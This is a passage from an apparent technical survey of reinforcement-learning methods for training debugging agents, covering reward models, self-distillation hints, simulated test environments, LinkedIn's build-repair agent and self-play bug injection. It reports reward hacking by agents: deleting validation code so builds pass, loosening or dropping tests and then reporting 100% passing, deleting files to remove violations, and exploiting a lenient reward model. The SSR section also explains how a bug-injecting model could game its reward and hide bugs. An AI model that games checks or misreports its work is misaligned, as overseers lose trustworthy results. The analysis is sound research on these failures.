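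| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 11.3% |
| Imitation | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 36.1% | 16.4% |
| Imitation, then PPO with $R_{\text{seq}}$ | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| Imitation, then PPO with both reward models | 40.7% | 24.8% |

Most of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified came from scoring the whole patch. Dividing the credit within the patch added 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). In one of three training runs, it turned 30 failures into successes and 18 successes into failures. It also added 5.6 points on Java and 2.3 points to the GRPO score on SWE-bench Verified.

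The score also depends on the size of the parts that share the reward. Spreading the reward evenly over all tokens gave 37.6% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly less than using $R_{\text{seq}}$ alone. Dividing it among larger blocks of the patch gave 39.1%, and dividing it among program statements gave 40.3%. If only 20 of a patch's 100 tokens are edits, concentrating the reward on them could in theory cut the variance of the updates to a fifth. The measured signal-to-noise ratio of the updates rose by 29%.

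These finer rewards are less certain than test results. Given a better and a worse patch, $R_{\text{seq}}$ ranked them correctly 82.4% of the time. It receives the patch but not the bug report, so it lacks direct evidence of whether the user needed `>` or `>=`. But adding the report lowered the final score from 40.7% to 39.4%. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward model then learned to recognize easy bugs instead of good patches.

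Partial credit for passing tests can reward a patch that doesn't fix the bug. An average SWE-Gym task has 760 tests, and only about ten fail before the patch. If the reward is the share of all tests that pass, a patch that fixes nothing and breaks nothing would score nearly 99%.

The labels for $R_{\text{line}}$ are rougher still. If a patch passes, every span counts as good, including the reworded log message. If it fails, the training program counts as bad any edited span on the path shown by the stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the test failed. Where the trace is unclear, the program uses cruder rules. Human checkers agreed with 41 of 50 labels taken directly from a trace, but with only 32 of 50 from a rule based on function names. Dividing the credit added 3.6 points on test bugs that resembled training bugs with clear traces, and 1.1 points on the others.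 This supports the advice from Masud and colleagues, since the finer reward helped most where its evidence was best.

Using a trace to assign blame also doesn't work when the mistake is a missing edit. For one matplotlib bug, the BoostAPR model correctly changed the colour-bar file but left out a necessary change to the figure file. If the failing test's trace runs through the colour-bar code, the correct edit gets the blame.

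### A hint at the faulty step

Composer 2.5 works as an agent, so it makes many of its mistakes long before it has a patch to divide. In Cursor's example, the agent calls a tool that does not exist, gets the error "Tool not found", carries on with valid calls and may still repair the bug. One bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward.

Cursor therefore adds a correction at that turn. The training program inserts a short hint into the model's input, in this case a reminder with a list of the available tools, and computes the model's new probabilities for the next token. The model with the hint acts as a teacher for the same model without it, the student. An extra term in the training objective moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole attempt continues at the same time.

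The extra term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), which describes a similar method, uses a form known as reverse KL. For a single token it is

$$D = \sum_a p_{\text{student}}(a)\, \ln \frac{p_{\text{student}}(a)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(a)}$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose that, without the hint, the model gives 60% to the missing tool and 40% to a valid one, and that the hint changes this to 5% and 95%. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95) = 1.14. If training brings the student to 20% and 80%, the divergence falls to 0.14. The model is then less likely to call the missing tool even when it gets no hint.

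This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. It can work because a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can write one unaided, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026). In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a related method that gives the teacher feedback from the environment needed fewer attempts than GRPO on reasoning tasks. The gains were larger for larger models, and weaker models could do worse than with GRPO. Results also depended on the quality of the feedback.

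A wrong hint is the most obvious new source of error. The hint about the missing tool is reliable because the harness can check which tools exist. A hint that the fault lies in another file requires a diagnosis of the bug, and if that diagnosis is wrong, training still moves the model towards the wrong answer. An error message alone may not be enough to write a good hint, because it doesn't show what the agent should have done.

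Correcting one turn can also miss a much earlier mistake. For example, an agent might decide at the start not to reproduce the bug, then make a series of sensible edits to the wrong function. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that self-distillation with only local corrections can settle on an inferior policy, even in a two-step problem, because early choices get no credit for their later effects. Cursor's method is less exposed to this because the reward for the whole attempt still reaches the early choices, though only as a weak signal.

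A less visible risk is that self-distillation can make models express less uncertainty as they reason, as *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found in experiments on mathematics. This is probably because the teacher expresses less doubt when it has extra information, and the student copies that confidence without having the information. The experiments did not cover debugging, but a debugging agent that no longer wrote "this may not be the cause" might also check its diagnosis less often.

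Cursor says Composer 2.5 is a substantial improvement on Composer 2, but the improvement can't be attributed to the hints alone, because the new model also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In some of these, an agent deletes a feature from a codebase and the model has to write it again, with the tests as the reward. The model found ways to avoid this work, once recovering the signature of a deleted function from a cache that a type checker had left behind. Cursor detected such cases with separate monitoring tools.

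### Predicting the test results

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, keep the pass-or-fail reward but train models to predict it without running the code. A debugging agent can still open, search and edit real files, because these actions need no special set-up. When it tries to run a program, a language model predicts the output, error messages and exit code. When it submits its patch, a second model writes a test report and then assigns a reward of 0 or 1. Both models learned from recordings of real runs. They also receive the reference fix, which the agent does not see.

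This makes projects usable even if nobody can get them to build. The team collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories and added them to existing collections. On SWE-bench Verified, scored with real tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 6.2% to 52.0% after imitating successful trajectories from the simulated environment, and to 55.0% after reinforcement learning there. In a separate comparison using 5,700 trajectories from each source, the score after imitation was 52.2% with simulated trajectories and 51.4% with real ones.

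The predictions are still a poor substitute for real command output while an agent is working. A fixed agent, MiniMax-M2.1, solved 68.4% of the benchmark with real output, 60.2% with output from the 72-billion-parameter predictor, and 55.2% with output from the 32-billion-parameter version, which the team used for reinforcement learning. Imitation learning may be less affected because the team kept only trajectories that the reward model judged successful.

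The reward model is much less accurate than running the tests. The 32-billion-parameter version agreed with the real tests on 75.4% of patches, and 22% of the patches it accepted had failed them. Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it accepts about 27% of failing patches and 77% of passing ones. If these rates also hold for a harder bug, where two of eight patches are correct, it would accept on average 1.5 correct patches and 1.6 wrong ones, so about half of the positive rewards would go to wrong patches, even if the tests themselves made no errors.

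The same model can choose among finished patches, and using it to pick the best of eight raised the score from 55.0% to 68.2%. But its input includes the bug's tests and the reference fix, which don't exist for an unfixed bug, so this result doesn't show how well it would choose in ordinary use.

In a smaller experiment, training the reward model to reason before writing the report raised its accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. Sun and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning with each version of the reward model. With the reasoning version, rewards rose steadily and the agent's attempts became slightly shorter. With the other, the attempts suddenly became much shorter after about 20 updates, because the agent had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the reward model accepted.

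## LinkedIn: training on failed builds

The agent trained in SWE-World learned to exploit a model that predicted test results. LinkedIn instead trained a debugging agent on the outcomes of real builds, as it described in October 2025. A build is the automatic process that fetches a program's libraries, compiles its code and usually runs its tests. A failed build leaves a log of the errors, and the project's history later records the change that fixed it. A company therefore collects repair tasks even if nobody writes a bug report.

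### The repair loop and its simplified copy

LinkedIn's deployed system reads the log of a failed build and picks one error. It looks up how developers fixed similar errors, writes a patch and rebuilds. It retries if the build fails again. It may need several rounds because one error can hide another. For example, a compiler can't report a mistake in the code until the build has fetched the libraries. The lookup can make a large difference. *RETRACE* (Muna, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) found that past fixes raised one agent's success rate on open-source build failures from 19.6% to 31.9%.

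The agent can search, read and write files and run shell commands. It also has tools made for LinkedIn's most common failures. One upgrades a library, another removes a library from the project's specification, and a third upgrades Gradle, a widely used build program, in a single call that needs no further details. The agent can also query an internal knowledge base and run a full build to check its work. Its instructions are never to give up or ask for confirmation. Each attempt is limited to 50 steps.

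In the team's example prompt, the error is an outdated version of Gradle, and the prompt recommends the tool that upgrades it. The diagnosis is already complete, so the agent only has to carry out the upgrade and make sure the build works.

An attempt succeeds if the build passes after the patch. This reward covers faults that a fail-to-pass test would miss, such as a library that no longer exists, but the build may not check the repair itself.

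The reward was also slow, since a build took about four minutes on average and occasionally up to an hour. Before training, the policy, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, needed about 12 turns when it succeeded. When it failed, it averaged about 30 and often reached the limit. To run reinforcement learning on a large scale, the team therefore built a simplified pipeline, separate from the deployed program, and favoured codebases that were quicker to build than the company's average.

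### Fixes that no longer build

The data came from about 1,000 real failures, which the team split by time, training the model on earlier failures and testing it on later ones. A random split would have made the test easier, because a single withdrawn library can break many builds in the same week, and those related failures would then be divided between the training and test sets.

About 40% of the developers' past fixes no longer produced a working build. An unchanged fix can stop working because a build depends on things outside the codebase. If a build file specifies the latest version of a library, it may get a different version each month. A package server may delete an old version, or an automatic upgrade may bring in an incompatible one.

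This decay removes the usual evidence that a task has a solution. The pipelines for SWE-Gym and SWE-Universe keep a task only if the reference fix turns failure into success, and a similar rule would discard two-fifths of LinkedIn's history. If the trainer keeps the decayed tasks, an agent that reproduces the developer's correct patch gets no reward, which is a false negative not caused by any flaw in the original patch or build.

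Suppose eight attempts under GRPO all repair the original error, but another library has broken since that error was logged. If only one attempt also happens to upgrade that library, training reinforces that attempt and discourages the other seven, even though they correctly repaired the logged error. Fixing the current build is a useful skill, but the policy learns to associate the upgrade with an unrelated error message.

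To address this, LinkedIn pinned each library to an exact version and disabled automatic upgrades, which made builds more reproducible across the roughly 1,000 failures. Pinning can't help when the required version is no longer available. It also makes the training environment more stable than live use, where libraries keep changing while the agent works and those changes cause many of the failures it has to repair.

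Decay on this scale also occurs outside LinkedIn. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) reports successful rebuilds for 83.7% of 18,904 package versions from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. That is close to a best case, because every package in the sample had once been reproducible bit for bit. *RELAY* (Nourry and Higo, 2026) reports a much worse result for 14,159 old cases from OSS-Fuzz, a service that searches open-source programs for crashes. Each program had built successfully when the service found the crash, but 69.7% of the cases now failed, even after an existing tool had tried to restore their original environments. The 69.7% includes failures of the researchers' own infrastructure, and the three studies count failures differently, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

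Training only on recent failures may not avoid the problem. Nourry and Higo compared older and newer broken builds within 23 projects and found no consistent difference in how many they could restore. The older half did worse in five projects and better in ten. Projects differed much more from one another, with the share of builds left unrestored ranging from 3% to 100%. Dropping the projects that are hardest to rebuild would yield more tasks per hour of work, but the policy would get little practice on the codebases where builds are most fragile.

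### Gains in one pipeline and not the other

LinkedIn first trained the Qwen model by supervised fine-tuning on trajectories GPT-4.1 had produced in the full pipeline. The fine-tuned model performed about as well as GPT-4.1, and the team also compared the two on live failures for nine days. The team describes the model as 56 times smaller, which implies that GPT-4.1 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has not published its size. The live comparison is good evidence that imitation produced a usable model that costs less to run, but it was short and tested the model before reinforcement learning.

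The team then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning in the simplified pipeline. The model's success rate in that pipeline rose from 7% to 27% on the validation failures and from 17% to 24% on the test failures.

The test set is small, so the confidence interval around each rate is wide. For two rates measured on $n$ independent failures each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is approximately

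$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.17 \times 0.83 + 0.24 \times 0.76}{n}}$$

With 100 failures, the margin is 11 points, which is more than the seven-point gain. Reducing it to seven points takes about 250 failures. Comparing the two models failure by failure can narrow the margin, and the 20-point gain on validation would be clear even with 100 failures. But teams normally use validation results to choose among versions of a model, which tends to make those results look better than later ones. The starting scores also call for caution, because before reinforcement learning the same model scored ten points higher on the test failures than on the validation failures. That difference between the two sets is larger than the seven-point test gain after training.

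Running each failure several times reduces uncertainty less than the same number of independent runs would, because runs on one failure share its difficulty. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, gives an example from a study in which agents repaired planted violations of project rules. One set-up succeeded in 69% of 125 runs, five on each of 25 code changes. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 60% to 76%. Resampling whole code changes gives 54% to 82%.

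When the LinkedIn team moved the reinforcement-trained model into the full pipeline, the gains were only marginal. The fine-tuned model had the opposite problem, matching GPT-4.1 in the full pipeline but doing poorly in the simplified one. The company, the programming tools and the general kind of fault were the same in both pipelines, but the program around the model was different.

That is a surprisingly small change to undo most of the benefit. One likely explanation is that the policy had learned when to call particular tools in response to inputs of a particular form. In the full pipeline, the results also depend on which error the system picks and which past fixes it retrieves. If it picks the wrong error, a policy that is better at repairing a given error would do little to improve the results. Finding out which stage reduced the gain would require testing each one separately. A later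 section covers evidence on transfer to new codebases, which is a larger change than this one.

Longer reasoning didn't help either. With Qwen's "thinking mode" on, the model writes out its reasoning before each action. This reasoning took up more than 60% of the tokens in the untrained model's trajectories, but results were equal to or worse than those without it. How much the agent ran commands was a better indicator of success. Excluding reasoning, shell output made up 27% of the tokens in successful attempts and 7% in failed ones. The successful attempts may have been easier to investigate, so this doesn't prove that running more commands would have made the failed ones succeed.

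### Upgrade and rebuild

Reinforcement learning made the agent more likely to upgrade dependencies and rebuild to check whether that had worked. This is a sensible response to LinkedIn's failures. Of 2,469 errors from the simplified pipeline, the team classed 81.1% as dependency-related, including outdated packages, missing files and duplicate libraries. Build tool faults were the next largest category at 5.3%, and test failures accounted for only 3.5%.

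The 81.1% is probably somewhat too high. The team put each error in the first category whose keywords it matched, and checked for "dependency" or "dependencies" first. The outdated Gradle version in the example prompt is a build-tool problem, but this rule would count it as dependency-related because its error message warns of incompatibility with newer "plugins and dependencies".

Even so, an engineer who joined LinkedIn might well learn the same habit. Whether it counts as expertise depends on how the agent handles other errors. For example, a hypothetical policy that repairs 28% of dependency errors and 5% of all others would score about 24% on LinkedIn's mix. *CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) found a very different mix in open-source Python projects, where dependency issues made up 148 of 893 failure labels, or 17%. The same policy would score about 9% there.

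The mix of causes varies in other collections too. *PhantomRun* (2026) reports that hardware-related dependency issues dominate build failures in four open-source projects for embedded devices. A newer library may not fix those issues. *EvidenT* (2026) examined 100 failed package builds and attributed 21 to dependencies and 44 to failing tests. An agent that starts by upgrading a dependency would waste its first steps on most of those builds.

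Dependency errors also seem to be harder to fix without LinkedIn's tools. The best of four models that Muna and colleagues tested repaired 10 of 148 dependency errors, compared with 43 of 121 formatting errors. A formatting error identifies the line to change, but a version conflict doesn't show which library's version to change. LinkedIn's upgrade tool can run without a version number, and some prompts recommend the fix. Part of the expertise is therefore in the tools rather than the policy, which may be another reason the training transferred poorly. The comparison with LinkedIn isn't exact, because each of the four models had only one chance to submit a patch.

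Rebuilding has a weakness as a learned habit because some failures go away without repair. Of 2,451 broken builds that Nourry and Higo tried to restore, 286 (11.7%) later built without a patch, for reasons the researchers could not determine. They then reran 50 builds that had succeeded after a repair, each with and without the repair. In the 49 pairs with usable results, 24 builds needed the repair and 25 passed either way.

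A reward based on the build doesn't distinguish between these cases. An agent that upgrades a library and then gets a passing build is rewarded for the upgrade, even if rebuilding alone would have been enough. Repeated attempts make this more likely. If a temporary fault gives each rebuild an independent 5% chance of passing, ten rebuilds have a 40% chance of at least one pass. A simple control would be to rebuild the patched and unpatched code at the same time and give no reward when both pass. This would double the number of final builds, which take about four minutes each.

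Upgrading is still often the right answer. Nourry and Higo could identify the last change before success for 415 of the builds their system restored. In 326 of them, that change altered a library's source or version, the build tools or another part of the build environment. In the other 89, it only retried an operation or refreshed stored data.

Their system also shows that a method can succeed on some failures without generalizing to others. It applied fixed repair rules, each derived by a language model from a few examples, and 52 of these rules helped restore 469 builds. When the researchers tried the finished set of rules on 400 held-out cases, mostly from kinds of failure they had not yet worked on, it restored none. A trained policy is more flexible because it can read a new error and try something else. But a higher success rate on familiar failures would do little to show whether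 the policy had learned to diagnose them or had learned a few reliable responses. Failures that an upgrade makes worse would be a better test, since a policy that understood the error would not upgrade the library.

### Removing the validation code

The LinkedIn team also ran a much longer experiment, in which 3,000 training steps raised the success rate to 65%, but the agent had learned to remove validation code, which checks whether the program is correct. A build fails when one of its steps reports an error, so an agent can make it pass by deleting that step. On a graph of rewards, this run would still look like the best result of the project.

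The team had switched off its judging model for this run, so a passing build was enough to earn the reward. Deleting a check to make a build pass is reward hacking, and training favored it because each real repair requires a new diagnosis, while deleting a check works in much the same way on every codebase. The 65% therefore can't be compared with the 24% or 27% from the shorter training, because nobody can tell from the rate alone how many of the builds contained a repair.

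Agents also remove checks without any such training. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent assigned to repair tests loosened one that required the value 5 so that it accepted almost any value. It silently dropped another test that it had failed to repair, then reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. Because agents already do this, reinforcement learning can make it more frequent from the start of training.

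Wynter measured a related shortcut in the study of planted rule violations. An agent could remove a violation by deleting the new file that contained it, but this also removed the feature that the file provided. Working alone, Claude Fable 5.1 deleted or emptied a newly added file, or undid the change, in 44 of 125 runs. Counting every removed violation as a success would have given it a success rate of 80%, although it had repaired only 45%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in only 13 runs, but it also left many more violations in place.

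An explicit check for deleted files prevented most of this. Among agents that received a list of the violations, turning the check on reduced such removals from 17 to 0 for Fable, from 29 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 19 to 7 for Haiku. Wynter's company sells the checker, though a separate program scored the results. None of the models was trained against the check, so the experiment doesn't show how long it would keep working during 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

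LinkedIn's agent is harder to police in this way because deletion is sometimes the correct repair. One of its tools removes libraries, which is the right fix for a duplicate library, but a rule against all deletions would reject it. Restoring the original validation code before the final build would be more precise, much as Magnuson and colleagues restored the original test files before grading. This check would still reject correct repairs to the validation code itself, so a judging model would have to decide those cases.

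## Self-play SWE-RL: an agent that creates and repairs its own bugs

LinkedIn could train only on builds that had already failed, and about 40% of the developers' fixes for them no longer worked. An agent that breaks working code on purpose has neither problem, because it can always make another bug, and the original code is a known repair. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) train one model, with a single set of weights, to play two roles. One prompt makes it an injector, which puts a bug into a codebase, and another makes it a solver, which repairs the bug. Despite its name, self-play SWE-RL (SSR) bases its reward on running tests rather than on text similarity, which Meta's earlier SWE-RL used.

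Self-play is best known from AlphaZero, a program that learned go, chess and shogi by playing against itself with only the rules as input. SSR's input is a container with a codebase and its libraries. It doesn't include a bug report, a test command or the name of the programming language, so the injector has to use a shell and an editor to work out the language and how to run the tests.

### What the injector submits

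Suppose the injector receives the invoicing program after its repair. It finds a test that expects two pages for 100 invoices and three for 101, and changes the page calculation back to `n // size`. Its submission, called a bug artifact, has five parts:

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Test script | Runs the tests that the injector has chosen |
| List of test files | Names the files that the harness restores before grading |
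| Test parser | Converts the test output into a pass or fail for each test |
| Bug-injection patch | Breaks the code, here by restoring `n // size` |
| Test-weakening patch | Hides the bug, here by deleting the check on 101 invoices |

The injector is instructed to create a bug either by removing code from several files or by searching the project's history for old fixes and improvements and undoing them. In both cases the program must still run, so that the bug is more than a syntax error.

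The harness then checks that:

- the listed test files exist in the original code and include every file that the test-weakening patch changes;
- the parser reads the test output reliably;
- enough tests pass on the original code;
- the bug-injection patch changes enough code files;
- enough of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place;
- some of those failing tests pass again after the tests are weakened;
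- every changed code file contributes to the bug.

The last check is inverse mutation testing. Ordinary mutation testing makes small changes to correct code to see whether the tests fail. The inverse version starts with the broken code and restores one file at a time to see whether a failing test now passes. Suppose the injector changes the page calculation in `pages.py` and also rewords a log message in `export.py`. When the harness restores only `pages.py`, the test for 101 invoices passes, so that file is part of the bug. When it restores only `export.py`, the test still fails, so `export.py` is not part of the bug and the harness rejects the artifact.

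This check also excludes some real bugs. Restoring each changed file on its own must make at least one failing test pass, so the check rejects a bug whose failing tests pass only when two files are restored together. This favours bundles of separate faults over a single fault that requires coordinated changes.

### A test in place of a bug report

Before the solver starts, the harness applies both patches and deletes the project's version history, which could reveal the original code. The solver gets no bug report. It gets the test-weakening patch in reverse, so the deletion of the check on 101 invoices becomes an addition. A fixed message explains that these changes improve the test suite, that the code does not yet pass, and that the solver should fix it. After the solver submits a patch, the harness restores the listed test files, runs the test script and assigns the reward:

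$$r_{\text{solve}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{all tests pass} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Wei and colleagues tried having the model write bug reports, but the reports copied the tests, made little sense or were all alike. The team attributes this partly to the base model's limited language ability.

When tests serve as instructions, the solver can read the check that decides its reward. This makes the patch `if n == 101: return 3` an even more obvious shortcut than it was with the user's report. The team did not observe this kind of overfitting, but lists it as a limitation and suggests keeping some tests private.

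SSR also depends more on human work than its short list of inputs suggests. The injector is instructed to find existing test files with a minimum number of passing tests. The solver's specification is therefore usually part of a test that a developer wrote, and a codebase with poor tests would offer little to train on.

### What the injector earns

The injector's reward depends on the solve rate $s$, the share of the solver's attempts, typically eight, that repair the bug:

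$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{the artifact fails a check} \\ -\alpha & s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - (1+\alpha)s & 0 < s < 1 \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the value used in the experiments, the rewards for a valid bug are:

| Successful repairs | Solve rate | Injector's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.775 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | −0.575 |
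| 8 of 8 | 1 | −0.8 |

The formula encourages bugs that the solver can repair, but only in a small share of its attempts. A bug that the solver repairs more than about 56% of the time earns a negative reward.

Aiming for exactly one success in eight would be risky, because a bug that hard often produces none. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the injector's expected reward works out as

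$$1 - 1.8\left[\,p + (1-p)^8\,\right]$$

When $p$ is 1/8, all eight attempts fail 34% of the time and the average reward is only 0.16. The average reward is highest, at 0.37, when $p$ is about 0.26, though Wei and colleagues put the best value at around 0.2. For FrogNano, Kim and colleagues aimed for bugs that the solver repairs half the time, which would give an average reward of 0.09 here.

### Failed repairs as new bugs

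When the solver fails, SSR can use its failed patch to make another bug. Suppose the solver replaces `n // size` with `n // size + 1`, which fails the tests because it adds an empty page for 100 invoices. SSR leaves this patch in the code and has the solver try again with the same tests and no memory of the previous attempt. The solver now has to repair its own mistake, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug.

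Of these systems, SSR learns from failure most literally. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a failed attempt once, to make similar actions less likely, but SSR also turns it into a new task, called a higher-order bug. These bugs add variety because repairing deleted code mostly means writing it again, while a failed repair usually leaves code that is complete but wrong, as bugs in real projects tend to be.

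The team stops at the second order because further rounds would be more likely to duplicate existing bugs. In the example, a failed repair of `n // size + 1` could easily be `n // size`, the original bug. None of the paper's ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) leaves out higher-order bugs, so their contribution to the results is unknown.

### Results and ablations

The base model was CWM-sft, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Training ran for 150 updates on about 2.5 billion tokens and used 512 H100 processors, 448 of them to generate attempts. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The self-play tasks didn't include the ordinary-language bug descriptions used in both benchmarks, so practice with that format doesn't explain the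 gains.

Almost any reinforcement learning may quickly improve a model that has had none, so comparing SSR with another trained model is a fairer test of self-play than comparing it with the starting model. Wei and colleagues trained a baseline from the same model, with the same containers and settings, but gave it bug reports and tests written or curated by people. SSR stayed ahead of this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. The paper gives a standard error of about two points for comparisons between two models on SWE-bench Verified. SSR's gain of 10.4 points over the starting model is far larger than that, but a lead over the baseline of less than four points in any single measurement could be chance. Successive measurements of one training run are also not independent, so a steady lead is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

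The ablations compare average scores over the 1,231 tasks in the two benchmarks:

- Training only the injector made the model worse at repair.
- Training only the solver, on bugs saved from earlier self-play, helped less than training both.
- Simply asking the model to introduce bugs gave the worst results of three injection methods, because the bugs shrank to one-line changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Removing code worked better, and mixing removal with undone historical changes worked best.
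- Replacing the injector's reward with +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one made almost no difference.

The last result means the shaped formula contributes very little. Wei and colleagues suspect that one noisy number is too little information for the injector to learn what makes a bug hard. They think the bugs still get harder as the solver improves because both roles use the same model. The experiment with saved bugs doesn't isolate this effect, because it also removed the practice the model gets from creating bugs, such as finding the tests and working out what they cover.

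The team also ran SSR on just 23 projects that appear in the benchmarks, using versions from before any of the test bugs, hoping to produce a specialist. This did no better than training on a larger set of other projects. The team could not train for longer because the model eventually began to produce gibberish.

### How an injector could game its reward

Unlike a go player, who can't change the rules, an injector can change the code and some of what surrounds it. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues show how a sufficiently capable injector could use this to earn the best possible reward while teaching the solver nothing.

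The simplest method is a test that passes at random with probability $p$. If the injector sets $p$ to 0.26, it earns 0.37 on average whatever the solver does. Banning random tests would not be enough, because the test could pass or fail according to a number computed from the text of the submitted code. The result would be the same every time for a given patch but unrelated to whether the patch is correct. The test could also check for the original code and always pass it. SSR restores the original test files before grading, but the injector still writes the test script and the parser, so it could put this logic there. Even if the test files, script and parser were all fixed, the injector could hide a random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the codebase so thoroughly that the solver could never find it.

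A less extreme injector might rely on a single adjustable source of difficulty. The paper's example is long multiplication. As the solver improves, the injector adds digits, which keeps the solve rate at its target, but the solver never practises anything new. In software, the injector could do the same by hiding one type of bug more and more deeply, or by chaining several moderately hard bugs.

The team did not report using either strategy in its experiments. It recommends basing the bugs on a large variety of real code and keeping the injector close to its original instructions. This makes the comparison with AlphaZero less encouraging, because the injector must not become too good at the self-play game.

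The injector also practises behaviour that would be harmful elsewhere. It is rewarded for breaking code and deleting the tests that would show the damage, and its instructions forbid comments that might reveal the bug. The team acknowledges the potential for misuse but tested the trained model only on repair, so the results don't show whether the model became more likely to weaken tests in other work.

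### Whether self-made bugs resemble real ones

A test can show that a change breaks a program, but not that a developer might have made that change. Synthetic bugs that do not adapt to the model in training had already raised this concern. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) created 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work. SWE-agent-LM-32B, whose trajectories Rajan later audited, was trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful repairs of these bugs and solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

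For some SWE-smith bugs, a language model was told to deliberately introduce a mistake into a working function. For others, the model rewrote a function from its name and description, with no mention of bugs, and the team kept the versions that broke a test. A program made further bugs through random edits, such as removing a condition, and a model made others by undoing old pull requests. The remaining bugs combined several of these. Yang and colleagues compared the methods by training a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 507 successful repairs of each kind. It solved 5.7% of SWE-bench Verified after training on deliberate bugs, 8.8% after rewrites, 8.6% after random edits and 9.2% after undone pull requests. The last three results are too close to rank, but the poor result for deliberate bugs agrees with the SSR ablation.

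BugPilot uses a more realistic setting, in which an agent introduces bugs by accident while adding a feature. Sonwane and colleagues compared these bugs with ones that the same agent introduced on purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of the accidental bugs, 54.6% of the deliberate ones and 65.9% of SWE-smith's. The team then trained a 32-billion-parameter model, which had scored 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified, to imitate about 1,200 successful repairs. Training on deliberate bugs left the score at 49.9%, while SWE-smith bugs raised it to 50.5% and accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%. Using reinforcement learning instead of imitation on the accidental bugs gave a score of 52.4%.

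The prompt for deliberate bugs suggested particular kinds, such as two parts of a program sharing data by mistake, and most of the resulting bugs were of those kinds. A broader prompt might have produced better training data, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of creating bugs deliberately rather than by accident.

The accidental bugs have a similar mix of types to those in SWE-bench, but the patches that introduce them are about 11 times as long as the benchmark's patches and change 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2. An agent could often make the broken tests pass by removing the new feature, which would earn the full reward unless other tests cover that feature.

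Sonwane and colleagues point out that a strong model may also eventually stop introducing bugs by accident when it adds features. They suggest using the model being trained to create bugs instead. SSR's higher-order bugs also come from the model being trained, but they too become rarer as the solver improves.

In *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three engineers compared pairs of bugs, one synthetic and one from SWE-bench Verified, and chose the one they would be more likely to meet in real development. Bugs made by rewriting functions won 51.8% of comparisons in the best set-up, while bugs that a model had inserted on request did substantially worse. The team's own method trains a model on 13,407 real fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code into faulty code. Its bugs won 55.9% of comparisons, or 61.2% when the model first described the bug in words. These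 scores measure how typical a bug looks, but they still support SSR's practice of reverting historical changes, which also derives bugs from real fixes.

Realism matters more in self-play because the bugs change as training continues. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to break and repair single Python functions. They tested it on 127 programming tasks, each with four versions of the bug, two involving human edits and two written entirely by models. The repair rate rose and then fell, most clearly on bugs that people had written or edited. The model had drifted towards creating bugs that were difficult but unlike any in the test.

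To prevent this, Choi and colleagues gave the model 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. The injector earned a bonus for bugs that resembled them, and the solver sometimes practised on them directly. The average repair rate was 36.1%, compared with 29.1% for ordinary self-play. Each measure alone added less than two points. Most of the improvement was on bugs written by models. On bugs written by people, the rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, a difference of about two bugs. The study also used single functions, which are much simpler than the codebases in SSR. SSR's injector has less room to drift because its instructions limit it to removing code or undoing historical changes. It is unknown whether SSR would drift in a longer run, because its training became unstable first.

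### Re-runs and successors in 2026

Two other teams ran their own versions of SSR as a baseline for new methods, and both found smaller gains:

| Team | Base model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | CWM-sft, 32B | +10.4 | +7.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | +4.4 | +3.4 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | not reported | +1.4 |

The results don't contradict the original, because the Qwen models were finished releases and probably had less left to gain from a first round of reinforcement learning. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. But the re-runs suggest that most models would gain less than 10 points.

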